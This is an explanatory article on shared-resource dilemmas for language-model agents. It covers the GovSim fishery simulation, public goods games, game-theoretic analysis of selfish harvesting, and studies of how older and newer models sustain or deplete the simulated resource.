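# Whether reasoning procedures improve cooperation in shared-resource dilemmas for AI agents

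## The shared-resource dilemma and how an agent can reason about it

In a shared-resource dilemma, each agent gains by taking more from a common resource, but all of them lose if everyone does. Fishing grounds, pastures and groundwater are the usual examples. In recent years researchers have also put AI systems into such dilemmas to see whether programs that act on their own will take less when the group needs them to.

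A much-used test is a simulated lake, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues built as part of GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent chooses its catch without seeing the others' choices, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 double back to 100, so the agents can repeat this catch indefinitely. If each takes 20, no fish remain to breed and the fishing ends in the first month. Over twelve months, each agent lands 120 tons in the first case and 20 in the second.

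No single agent controls the total catch. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the other four take 10 each. The lake drops to 40 tons and grows back only to 80. If all five then cut their catch to 6 tons for a month, the lake recovers, and they can return to 10. At the end of the year, the agent that overfished has 126 tons and each of the others has 116. If it had held back, every agent would have had 120, so it gained 6 tons while the group as a whole lost 10. If all five take 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake and it can't recover.

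The best-known version of the problem comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. Each herdsman asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1. The overgrazing does about as much harm, but all the herdsmen share it, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. He doubted that appeals to conscience would help, because he thought they work against the people who heed them. He proposed private property where someone can fence the resource, and otherwise laws and taxes, which he described as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

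The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that people who share a resource are often less helpless than Hardin's herdsmen. She and her colleagues compared case studies from around the world. Of the 44 groups of inshore fishers in these studies, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take. Groups that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, members who watched one another, and light punishments for first offences. Ostrom still expected ruin where users are strangers who cannot talk and so cannot reach agreements.

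### The rules of GovSim

A GovSim run lasts at most twelve months. At the start of each month, every agent privately names an amount of fish to catch, and all the requests take effect at once. If they add up to more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time to randomly chosen agents. A moderator then announces what each agent caught, and the agents talk in a group chat, where they can propose limits, complain or make non-binding promises. Each agent also writes notes for its planning. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses permanently.

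The instructions give each agent a name and a trade (John, a fisherman with four colleagues) and say that it earns a thousand dollars per ton. They explain the doubling and give an example in which the group catches 30 of 90 tons and the remaining 60 grow back to 100. They set the goal of the best income "in the long run over many months" and mention no final month. Piatti and colleagues worded the instructions to avoid pushing the agents towards either cooperation or greed. However, the long-run goal affects how to interpret GovSim results, because it gives even a purely self-interested agent a reason to keep fish in the lake. An agent that empties the lake in the first month may have miscalculated, or it may have expected the other four to empty it anyway.

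The sustainability threshold is the largest total harvest that leaves the resource no smaller next month. Piatti and colleagues write it as

f(t) = max { x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) },

where h(t) is the stock in month t, x is the group's harvest and g stands for regrowth. Because the remaining fish double, the threshold comes to half the stock: 50 tons from a full lake, 30 from a lake of 60. Split five ways, that is 10 tons each or 6. There is not much slack. Five agents who take 12 tons each leave 40, which grow to 80; the next month they leave 20, which grow to 40; in the third month they ask for more than the lake contains.

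GovSim presents this dilemma in three scenarios with identical mathematics. In the fishery, the agents catch fish. In the pasture, they are shepherds deciding how many flocks to graze on 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the pollution scenario, they own factories along a river, and each pallet of goods they produce pollutes 1% of the water. In the last two, the agent must also convert flocks into grass eaten or pallets into water polluted before it can calculate what is left. If a model succeeds in the fishery but fails in the pasture, the conversion or the story must be the cause, because nothing else differs.

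Piatti and colleagues score the runs on six measures. For two simple cases they come out as follows.

| Measure | What it records | All take 10 tons | All take 20 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Months before the resource collapses, at most 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Survival rate | Share of runs that reach month 12 | 100% | 0% |
| Total gain | One agent's catch over the whole run | 120 tons | 20 tons |
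| Efficiency | The group's catch as a share of the sustainable maximum, 600 tons | 100% | 17% |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality | 1 | 1 |
| Over-usage | Share of individual catches above the sustainable level | 0% | 100% |

Each measure can mislead when read alone. Five agents that take 5 tons each survive the full year but forgo half of what the lake could have given them. Equality is perfect even when all the agents deplete the lake, as long as they do so equally. Over-usage is also ambiguous. The original formula compares one agent's catch with a threshold for the whole group, so an agent that takes 20 tons from a full lake doesn't count as over-using it. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) rebuilt the fishery for simpler learning programs and divided the threshold by the number of agents, which is surely the sensible reading.

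Researchers still use the simulation widely and keep altering it. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, added a version in which housemates must clear away trash at some loss to themselves. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers groups of three as well as five. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the agents write fishing rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The original gives every agent the same role and the same right to fish, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) lets one agent seize whatever is left in the pool. Piatti and colleagues tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, which their makers have long since replaced, so a GovSim score is hard to interpret without its date.

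### Taking from a pool and paying into a pot

The lake is a common-pool resource: it is open to the whole group, and what one member takes is no longer there for the others. Economists also study a different dilemma, the public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally, whoever paid. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give the standard payoff to player i as

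π<sub>i</sub> = (e − c<sub>i</sub>) + αC / N,

where e is the sum each player starts with, c<sub>i</sub> is what player i pays in, C is the total that all N players pay in, and α is the multiplier, larger than 1 but smaller than N. Take their numbers, 20 tokens each, seven players and a multiplier of 1.6, and suppose all seven share one pot. If everyone pays in everything, each ends with 32 tokens. If nobody pays, each keeps 20. A player who keeps all 20 while the other six pay in full ends with about 47. This is free-riding, benefiting from others' contributions or restraint without contributing or holding back oneself. It pays because a token in the pot returns only 23 hundredths of a token to the player who put it there.

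Both games set the individual against the group, and Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006), in *The Role of Rivalry*, complained that researchers often treat them alike. They argued that the fundamental difference is the degree of rivalry. A fish caught by one boat is no longer available to another, whereas one person's use of a public good leaves it there for the rest. The working-paper version also shows that the two games cannot have the same game-theoretic structure.

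Two more differences between the fishery and the standard public goods game probably matter as much for agents that reason. First, this month's catch in the fishery affects next month's stock, so an agent that can look ahead can forecast the effects of its own catch. In the public goods game, the pot starts empty every round, so the agent can only forecast what the other players will do. Second, an agent that does nothing conserves the shared resource in the fishery but free-rides in the public goods game.

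Many experiments cited as evidence about shared resources are public goods games. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, introduce their subject with a shared resource that free-riders deplete, but in their main game four players pay into a pot that doubles, so there is nothing to deplete. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites public goods findings alongside findings from the commons. Even Piatti and colleagues call their three scenarios "a type of public goods game". Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish the two more carefully, describing contributing as the inverse of GovSim's problem. Whether a finding about giving carries over to taking is an open question in each case, regardless of what the experimenter calls the game.

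### Language models as decision-makers

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. It becomes an agent when other software gives it a description of a situation, reads a choice from its reply, carries out the choice and reports the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term only for AI that can plan towards goals and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. GovSim's agents are a narrow example. In the standard set-up, all five run on the same model, but each has its own name and memories. Once a month, the software gives each agent the rules, the date, its recent memories and the state of the lake, and prompts it for a number.

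Before it gives the number, a model can write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example from the fishery. The agent writes that all five fishermen have the same abilities and access and are competing for the same fish, considers what a stock that doubles can sustain, and asks for 10 tons. A user can get such steps from an ordinary model by requesting them, whereas developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain before every answer. In practice the distinction is blurry. GovSim's standard instructions already end with "Let's think step-by-step", so a comparison of ordinary and reasoning models on the lake is between less and more deliberation. A chain of thought may also leave out things that influenced the answer.

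### Four ways to decide on a catch

A decision procedure is the question an agent answers before choosing an action, together with the steps it uses to answer it. The procedure can come from the prompt, from training, or from the model's own chain of thought. Most of the research on shared resources has focused on four such procedures.

The first is Hardin's question of what an agent gains by taking one more. An agent that calculates its own gain treats the other agents' catches as fixed and looks for the catch that benefits it most. An agent that forecasts works out how many fish will be left in the lake if it takes 10 tons, or 15, and the others take what it expects. It then works out what that implies for the following months. Selfish and public-spirited agents can both use a forecast, because it covers only the consequences of a catch, not whose welfare should count.

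Longer deliberation is different because it sets how much the agent thinks but not what question it considers. The agent writes more steps, or reviews its first answer and decides again, which Li and Shirado call reflection. The extra steps might lead a greedy agent to consider long-term consequences, but they might equally lead one that habitually shares to realize that free-riding pays.

Universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. An agent tempted to take 20 tons would consider that if all five agents did so, the lake would be empty. Bharadwaj and colleagues use a closely related question from the economist John Roemer: "What is the strategy I would like all of us to play?" Universalization tests an action the agent already has in mind, so a modest catch of 5 tons would pass, whereas Roemer's question has the agent look for the best common action,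 which is 10 tons each when the lake is full.

An agent's catch alone doesn't show which reasoning procedure it used. Forecasting and universalization can both lead to a catch of 10 tons, and so can self-interest, if the agent cares enough about later months and trusts the other four. To test whether a procedure changes what agents take, and under what conditions, an experimenter has to keep the lake the same and change the prompt, the model or the training. The effect may also depend on who else is fishing, because asking what would happen if everyone took 10 tons doesn't tell an agent whether everyone will.

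## What self-interested calculation recommends

Hardin's herdsman adds an animal every time he calculates his own gain. Whether a selfish agent always takes more, and whether better reasoning about its own interest makes it take more still, depends on the game. In a survey of game theory on the commons, Faysse (2005) lists payoffs and repetition among the factors that can give users a reason to act in ways that benefit everyone. The three games below differ in these two respects. In each, the agents care only about their own payoff and make no arithmetic mistakes.

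### Paying into a pot

In the public goods game, a selfish agent doesn't even have to guess what the others will do. Split the total contribution C into the agent's own share, c<sub>i</sub>, and what the others pay in, C<sub>others</sub>. The payoff formula becomes

π<sub>i</sub> = e + αC<sub>others</sub>/N − (1 − α/N)c<sub>i</sub>.

The agent controls only the last term. In the earlier example, α/N is about 0.23, so each token the agent contributes leaves it about 0.77 tokens worse off, however much the others contribute. In game theory, contributing nothing is called a dominant choice, meaning it is best whatever the others do. When all seven agents contribute nothing, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning none can gain by changing its choice alone.

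An agent that gets better at selfish calculation should therefore contribute less to the pot. Piedrahita and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models contributed less than ordinary ones, but their prompts gave the agents no goal, whereas GovSim's instructions tell each fisherman to seek the best income for himself. A model that free-rides in the pot game has both adopted the goal of maximizing its own tokens and worked out how to do it. An agent that cared about the group's total would use the same arithmetic and contribute everything, because each token contributed becomes 1.6.

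In their version of the game, the agents choose each round between two groups, one whose members can reward and punish each other and one whose members can't. Each group shares out only its own pot, so a token returns 1.6 divided by the number of members, which is 0.23 if all seven agents are together and 0.8 if there are two. Giving nothing is therefore dominant only when an agent shares its group with others. An agent alone in its group gets back 1.6 for every token, so it should contribute all 20.

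### Fishing for one season

In a crowded fishery, each boat lowers the return on everyone else's effort. In a simple model of this, an agent that harvests x earns x(a − bX), where X is the total harvest of all N agents. The return on a unit is a when hardly anyone is fishing, and b is how much each additional unit lowers that return.

Take one agent and treat the others' harvest, X<sub>others</sub>, as fixed. It earns

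x(a − bx − bX<sub>others</sub>).

This is largest where the derivative is zero:

a − 2bx − bX<sub>others</sub> = 0, so x = (a − bX<sub>others</sub>)/(2b).

The more the others take, the less the agent should take, so it has no dominant choice and must guess. Only one set of harvests makes everybody's guess correct, though. If all N agents take the same amount, X<sub>others</sub> is (N − 1)x. Substituting this gives x = a/(b(N + 1)) for each agent and a Nash total of

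X = Na/(b(N + 1)).

A group deciding as one would instead maximize X(a − bX), which gives a total harvest of a/(2b). An equal share of this total is also what each agent would choose if everyone had to take the same amount. The group earns a²/(4b) at this optimum and Na²/(b(N + 1)²) at the Nash equilibrium, so selfish agents earn 4N/(N + 1)² of the optimum. That fraction is about 89% for two agents, 56% for five, and 40% for eight.

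As the number of agents grows, the Nash total approaches a/b, where the return on a harvest is zero. The economist Howard Scott Gordon reached this conclusion about open-access fisheries long before Hardin wrote about pastures. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Gordon's 1951 field study on Prince Edward Island, where landings had not risen in years even though the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. Gordon reasoned that a newcomer considers the average catch but ignores how much his arrival lowers everyone else's, so fishermen keep joining until the average catch just covers its cost. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) describes "overexploitation" as a sign that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent", meaning no surplus over the cost of fishing.

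Ostrom, Gardner and Walker studied the problem in the laboratory in *Rules, games, and common-pool resources*. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, describe the game with eight players, a = 18 and b = 0.25. The formulas give a total of 64 units taken at the Nash equilibrium and 36 at the optimum. The temptation to take more is large. Leaving aside a fixed starting sum, each player earns 40.5 if everyone takes an equal share of the optimum, 4.5 units. A player who takes 20 while the others still take 4.5 earns 102.5.

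The players could not talk or punish each other in this version. In the final round, with no later rounds to consider, three groups with 25 tokens each harvested 63, 64 and 78 in total, and three groups with 10 tokens each harvested 60, 63 and 70. Falk and colleagues consider these numbers very close to the selfish prediction. The 78 fits less well, because every unit harvested above 72 loses money and a selfish group would have stopped by then.

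A one-season commons can therefore fare worse than it would under correct selfish calculation. If eight players each put in ten tokens, they harvest 80 and lose 20 apiece. Calculating their own interests correctly would bring them down to 64, which is better but still far above 36. A restrained group harvesting 36 would harvest more if its members calculated the same way.

A harvest near 64 doesn't prove that everyone in the group was selfish either. In Falk and colleagues' model, many people dislike unequal outcomes and will limit their harvest if others do, but a single selfish player can be enough to bring the whole group to the Nash total. If a quarter of people are selfish, only about one in ten groups of eight has no selfish player.

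### A lake that grows back

The one-season model leaves out next year's fish. Gordon's model was also static. Three years later, according to Parent and colleagues, the biologist Milner Schaefer combined it with an account of how fish populations grow. Simply repeating the one-season game doesn't capture changes in the fish population. *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems* points out that most analyses of repeated games keep payoffs constant, but studying the destruction of a fishery or a groundwater basin requires payoffs that change with past use.

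GovSim's lake has payoffs of this kind. Suppose it holds 100 tons of fish and the other four agents take 10 each. The fifth can take the remaining 60 tons and leave no fish for any later month, or it can take 10 tons now and 10 every month after that.

To compare the two, the agent needs a discount factor γ, the value it puts on a ton next month relative to a ton now. If γ is 0.9, next month's ton counts as 0.9 and the following month's as 0.81. One can also read γ as the chance that the fishing will go on for another month. Restraint is worth

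V = 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + …

Everything after the first term is γ times the whole series, so V = 10 + γV, and V = 10/(1 − γ). Restraint pays when

10/(1 − γ) ≥ 60, so 1 − γ ≤ 1/6 and γ ≥ 5/6.

If 5/6 is the chance that fishing continues each month, fishing lasts six months on average. At 10 tons a month, the agent would catch 60 tons in that time, the same amount it could take at once.

Taking just a little extra is no better as long as the others stick to 10 tons. An extra ton now leaves one ton fewer to double, so the lake is two tons short next month, and the agent must give up both tons itself to restore it. Gaining one ton now and losing two next month leaves an agent worse off if its γ is above 1/2.

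The required patience rises with group size. If N agents share the sustainable 50 tons, each gets 50/N a month, and an agent that takes everything the others leave gets 50 + 50/N. The same steps give γ ≥ N/(N + 1), which is 1/2 for a sole owner, about 0.91 for ten agents, and more than 0.99 for two hundred.

These calculations are a special case of the folk theorem for repeated games, which shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in equilibrium if they respond to cheating in a way that makes it unprofitable. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* (Tarui, Mason and colleagues, 2006) cites a 1995 proof by Dutta that extends the theorem to resources whose stock changes. The paper's own condition for cooperation has the same form as the one for the lake: the value of cooperating for ever, starting from a full stock, must be at least as great as that of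 the best one-period grab.

How the group can punish a cheat depends on what fishing costs. In GovSim, fish cost nothing to catch, so the other agents can credibly threaten to empty the lake, because each would profit from its share. Tarui and colleagues study the more realistic case in which fish become more expensive to catch as they grow scarce, so emptying the water would lose money. Their players instead punish cheating by overfishing at a loss for one period, then let the stock recover and resume cooperating. In their numerical example, four players could sustain cooperation more easily than three because the punishment was shared among more players. In GovSim, an extra agent only makes restraint harder.

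### Two equilibria on one lake

If γ is at least 5/6, "everyone takes 10" can be an equilibrium. "Everyone takes all it can" is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. If the other four ask for the whole lake, it will be empty by the end of the month whatever the fifth agent does. If the fifth agent asked for only 10 tons, it would give up about half of the 20 it could have had and save no fish. *Joint Exploitation of a Productive Asset* cites two earlier analyses, from 1973 and 1980, that found similarly wasteful equilibria in games played over time.

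A selfish agent on the lake therefore faces a problem of expectations. Its best catch from a full lake depends on what it thinks the other four will do, both this month and after it has acted. For an agent with γ of at least 5/6, the answers are these:

| What the agent expects of the other four | Best selfish catch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They take 10 each, whatever it does | 10 tons | Each extra ton now costs it two next month |
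| They take 10 each, but empty the lake if anyone overfishes | 10 tons | A single grab of 60 is worth no more than 10 a month |
| They take 10 each, and join it in cutting back if the stock falls | More than 10 tons | An extra 10 tons now costs it only 4 next month |
| They take all they can | All it can get | The lake will be empty anyway |

The third row is the overfishing agent from the earlier example, which finished the year 6 tons ahead. Even a patient agent would overfish in this way, because the other four bear most of the burden of restoring the fish stock. The agent restrains itself only if it believes the others won't make up for its overfishing.

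How sure must it be that the others will conserve? Say that it gives a probability p to all four taking 10 every month, and otherwise expects all four to empty the lake at once. With γ = 0.9, restraint is worth 100 tons in the good case and 10 in the bad one. Grabbing is worth 60 and 20. Restraint is the better choice when

100p + 10(1 − p) ≥ 60p + 20(1 − p),

which works out to p ≥ 1/5. If the danger is that just one of the four grabs, the figure rises to about 38%, since a second grabber would then get 35 tons rather than 20. Either way, a patient selfish agent should hold back even when it thinks the lake will probably not survive. It has little to lose by trying.

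This makes it hard to describe the worst GovSim results as clever selfishness. In the main comparison in Piatti et al. (2024), seven of the thirteen models kept their resources going for 1.3 months or less on average. If those agents were being cleverly selfish, they must have been very impatient, despite their instructions, or very pessimistic about the others. More likely, they didn't do the calculation or got it wrong.

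Pessimism about the other agents can be justified, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues had five simple learning programs fish the lake, each adjusting its requests by trial and error to increase its own catch. They set γ to 0.9, which is above the threshold for five agents. After training, the programs requested an average of 48 tons each from a full lake and emptied it in the first month. However, half of their moves during training were random. Even if the other four had otherwise requested 10 tons each, their random requests would have raised their combined average to about 62 tons, more than the lake can replace, so a program had little to gain from restraint.

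People also struggle to reach the better equilibrium. Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, gave laboratory subjects a resource that their harvesting could destroy. One version of the game had a second equilibrium that was completely safe and brought in almost as much as the best possible plan, but the subjects did not settle on it. Agents may therefore fail to find a good equilibrium even when it would suit all of them.

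### When the agents know the last month

The calculations for the lake so far assume that another month may always follow. Suppose instead that the agents know the fishing ends after month 12. Fish left in the lake that month are worthless, so each agent asks for as much as it can get, and they divide the lake into roughly equal fifths. In month 11, an agent that leaves a ton in the lake turns it into two tons, but it will get only a fifth of those in month 12. That is 0.4 tons for the ton it gave up, so it takes the ton now. The other agents make the same calculation, and the lake is empty by the end of month 11. Any fish left in month 10 would be divided the same way in month 11, so nobody leaves any in month 10 either.

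The same argument applies to each earlier month back to month 1, so the agents empty the lake at once. This is backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then each earlier move in light of the later ones. It makes the lake much like the pot, with a return of 0.4 per ton instead of 0.23 per token. Falk and colleagues also apply it to costly punishment. Selfish players won't pay to punish anyone in the final stage, and everyone can foresee this, so the option to punish shouldn't change how much anyone takes. Real players did punish, and they took somewhat less when punishment was possible.

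Backward induction also requires an agent to be very confident that the others are selfish. If an agent expects the other four to take 10 tons a month until the end, it does best to take 10 tons a month for eleven months and grab 60 in the twelfth, for a total of 170. Grabbing in the first month would bring it only 60. A selfish agent that doubts whether the others will reason all the way back to the first month therefore has good grounds to wait.

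GovSim's instructions to its agents mention no final month, and the monthly prompts don't count down to one. An agent that takes the instructions at face value should expect well over six months of fishing, so it could justify restraint on selfish grounds. Newer models may have been trained on descriptions of GovSim, so they could know that the simulation ends after month 12 without being told. Announcing the last month changes what a selfish agent should do, even if the lake stays the same.

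The horizon matters for the pot as well. Suppose that nobody knows which round will be the last, and that all seven players stop contributing for good as soon as one of them free-rides. A player who keeps its 20 tokens gains about 15.4 in that round and loses 12 in every later one, because its payoff drops from 32 to 20. Contributing pays when

12γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 15.4,

so when γ is at least about 0.56. That is less patience than the lake demands. But in the pot game the threat does all the work. Against six players who would contribute whatever happened, a selfish agent should free-ride at any γ. Against four fishermen who would take 10 tons whatever happened, an agent with γ of at least 5/6 should still take 10, because if it empties the lake there will be no fish for it to catch next month.

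## Forecasting what a harvest does to the resource

A patient agent fishing the lake often has a selfish reason to limit its catch, but it can find that reason only by working out how its catch will affect the fish stock in later months. Piatti and colleagues suggested that most of the models they tested overfished because of "an inability to mentally simulate the long-term effects of greedy actions". If so, better forecasts should preserve the stock even if the agents' goals stay the same.

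An agent can get such a forecast wrong in several ways, for instance by leaving out the other four agents' catches or by looking only one month ahead. But an agent can also take 20 tons because it is impatient or expects the others to overfish, so a collapse alone doesn't show that any agent miscalculated.

### The original GovSim scores

Piatti and colleagues ran thirteen models fifteen times each, with five runs in each of the fishery, pasture and pollution scenarios. GPT-4o did best, reaching month 12 in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7, GPT-4-turbo with 6, Qwen-110B with 3 and GPT-4 with 1. With so few runs, the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. The other eight models never reached month 12. Four of them, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, ruined the resource in the first month of every run.

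The agents make their first catch before they have talked, so nobody has yet proposed a limit or broken one. An agent that takes 20 tons at that point can't be retaliating.

The models did better in the fishery than in the other two scenarios. Piatti and colleagues suggest this may be because the shepherds and factory owners have a second quantity to track. The difference in performance fits the forecasting explanation well, since the incentives are the same in all three scenarios.

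A group can also survive without forecasting accurately. When Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery runs, GPT-4o's agents lasted all twelve months, but each caught only 71 tons of a possible 120. That is about 6 tons a month, while a correct calculation gives 10, which is exactly what GPT-4-turbo's agents took. Both models get a perfect score for survival, although GPT-4o survived through caution rather than an accurate forecast.

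### Four tests of the skills involved

Piatti and colleagues gave the models four written tests outside the simulation to find out what the successful ones were good at. Each test had 150 problems, which a program generated by varying the numbers in a template. They then compared each model's test score with its average survival time. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in survival time that a straight line through the test scores accounts for.

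| Test | What the model has to do | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | Apply the rules of the scenario in simple reasoning problems | 0.69 |
| Sustainable action | Choose its own harvest, without any group discussion | 0.92 |
| Threshold, with an assumption | Calculate the sustainable limit, told that everyone harvests equally | 0.76 |
| Threshold, with beliefs | Calculate the limit after forming its own belief about the others | 0.82 |

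These fits are close, but they don't show that forecasting keeps the lake from collapsing. GPT-4o differs from Llama-3-8B in size, training data and much else, and larger models tend to do better on most tests, so an unrelated test, such as spelling, might have predicted survival too. The fit also depends heavily on a few models, because eight of the thirteen in the main comparison lasted less than two months on average.

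The test with the closest fit is probably the least informative about forecasting. Choosing a harvest in a written problem is almost the same task as an agent's first month in the simulation, which would explain the close fit. A model that predicted the effects of fishing perfectly but gave no weight to the lake's future would fail this test, as would a model that couldn't multiply. No model chose a sustainable harvest in more than 30% of these problems, even though GPT-4o's groups survived more than half their runs. Piatti and colleagues attribute the difference to the groups' conversations.

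Better evidence would come from improving the forecast while keeping the model the same. Piatti and colleagues did something like this when they told agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated limit, which added four months to average survival. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, attribute most of the benefit of such prompts to the stated limit. That supports the forecasting explanation, because agents given the limit no longer have to calculate it, but the limit may also hint at what the experimenter wants. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a 2025 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a common pool better than short-sighted agents did.

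*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also includes its own versions of the skill tests, with 50 questions each, for six models released in 2024 and 2025. All six were nearly perfect at computing the next round's pool. They also chose a sustainable plan over an immediate grab in 92% to 96% of problems that asked for the highest payoff over several rounds. Scores for choosing a sustainable harvest still correlated with survival when all agents had equal power (0.74), but with only six models this could be chance (p = 0.091). The correlation also depends on one model, o4-mini, which scored 82% and survived 40% of its runs. The other five scored 86% or more and survived every run.

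GPT-4o-mini's results are the most puzzling of the six. It scored 100% on choosing a sustainable harvest, and its groups of equals survived all twelve rounds. Yet in the GovSim fishery, Curvo and colleagues found that it emptied the lake in the first month, with every agent taking 20 tons. Different payoffs may explain part of this gap. In GovSim, a fish left in the lake earns nothing until somebody catches it. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, the agents also share a payment each round based on what remains in the pool. A unit taken from the pool is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, while a unit left there is worth 0.75 to each of the four agents, including the one that left it. Taking a unit therefore gains an agent only 0.25, so it gives up little by holding back, even if it considers only the current round.

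### Newer models on the lake

Piatti and colleagues concluded in 2024 that only the largest and most powerful models could sustain a resource, but that stopped being true within about a year. Curvo and colleagues, who tested only the fishery because they had about 70 hours of computing time, confirmed the pattern for the older models and added the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3. Its agents lasted all twelve months and caught 119 of the possible 120 tons each. Small models still failed, with Qwen2.5-7B lasting one month and Qwen2.5-0.5B little more.

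van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, tested Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a distilled version of R1, a smaller model trained on R1's written answers. They found that models trained for reasoning outperformed general-purpose models of similar size but used more computation. Silverio et al. found that one such distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the resource with 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as the Llama-3-70B model that had failed every run in 2024.

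Comparing models of similar size rules out size as an explanation, which the original correlation couldn't do, but it doesn't isolate forecasting. A reasoning model writes more before it answers, and a distilled model may learn restraint from its teacher as well as arithmetic. GovSim was also public by then, so some newer models may have been trained on text about it. Still, if models were overfishing because they were clever and greedy, training that made them cleverer should not have reduced overfishing.

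The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, by contrast, describes such failures as "not merely a consequence of insufficient reasoning", citing findings by Li and Shirado and by Piedrahita and colleagues that reasoning models cooperate less. But those findings come mainly from public goods games, which have no stock to forecast. They limit how far the forecasting explanation extends but don't show whether it is right about the lake.

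*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026) reports more recent scores for eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B, with five runs each. In the version where agents could talk but not make laws, 29 of the 40 runs (72.5%) still had at least one agent fishing in round 12, and the average run lasted ten rounds. The rules are harsher than GovSim's, because each agent needs seven units a round and must drop out for good if it falls short and has no savings left. The full lake can supply 50 units a round and the five agents need only 35, so a group that forecast correctly could have kept everyone in, but only 21 of the 40 runs ended with all five agents remaining.

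In a harder version, the lake's capacity gradually shrinks from 100 to 65 units. There is just enough for everyone over the whole run, but only if the group saves some of the early surplus. Only 2 of the 40 runs reached the end without an agent starving. Agents need much more foresight here than in the original version, but even one bad round could also make a group fail. The eight models tested do not include any of the strongest available in late 2026, which may well do better.

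### The same sums with trash

If models fail because they can't work out the consequences of their actions, they should also fail in other scenarios with the same mathematics. Curvo and colleagues' trash scenario tests this. It keeps the mathematical structure of the fishery but changes the story to one in which housemates must take out enough trash each month to keep the house livable.

GPT-4o-mini, Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B lasted one month in the fishery but all twelve in the house. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B went from two months to twelve, Llama-2-7B from one to eleven, and Mistral-7B from one to eight. Only Qwen2.5-0.5B did worse in the house, where it failed immediately. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo sustained both the fishery and the house.

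This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the forecasting explanation, because a model that can't do the arithmetic for fish shouldn't be able to do it for trash. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models showed something like loss aversion, the human tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. They also noticed that the agents in the house discussed taking turns, which the agents in the fishery never did. People often rotate household chores, and the models may have learned this from human writing.

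The trash result may have a simpler explanation. Naming a large number destroys the resource in the fishery but protects it in the house, where the number is the amount of trash the agent takes out. A model that habitually named generous round numbers, without forecasting at all, would ruin the lake and keep the house clean. Since these models can succeed at the trash task without forecasting, their success there doesn't show that they can forecast.

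The agents' behavior in the house partly supports this reading. The amounts they removed were erratic, even with models that had fished steadily. DeepSeek-V3's agents, for example, agreed to each take out at least 15 units a month. One month they each removed only 7 to 14, then discussed lowering the minimum to 12 and having one volunteer take out 5 more. Agents that had worked out the required amount would have had less need to keep renegotiating it.

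Greed doesn't explain the results either. In the house, as in the public goods game, an agent free-rides by doing nothing, so purely greedy agents would be tempted to leave the trash to their housemates. Yet most of the models that had depleted the lake did their share. A model's behavior in the fishery is therefore weak evidence of its general motives, and good behavior in one scenario does little to show that it understands the resource.

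### A shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' choices with the choices that calculated strategies would have produced in the same situation. The four agents are electricity users that also generate power. Each has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 at night. To cover the gap of 2.75 kWh each, or 11 for the group, they can draw from a shared reserve. Each agent can also store power in its own battery, contribute some to the reserve, or switch off up to 3 kWh of its nighttime demand. Agents must buy any remaining shortfall from the public grid at a high price.

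The reserve holds 60 kWh, starts half full, and refills each day by

rS(1 − S/K),

where S is the amount in the reserve, K is its capacity and r is the regrowth rate. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full and stops when it is empty. With r at its lowest setting, 0.611, the half-full reserve gains about 9.2 kWh a day, which is 1.8 short of the group's demand. If the agents let it fall to 15 kWh, it gains only 6.9, and the shortfall grows to 4.1. Heavy use and deep discharge also wear down the capacity itself.

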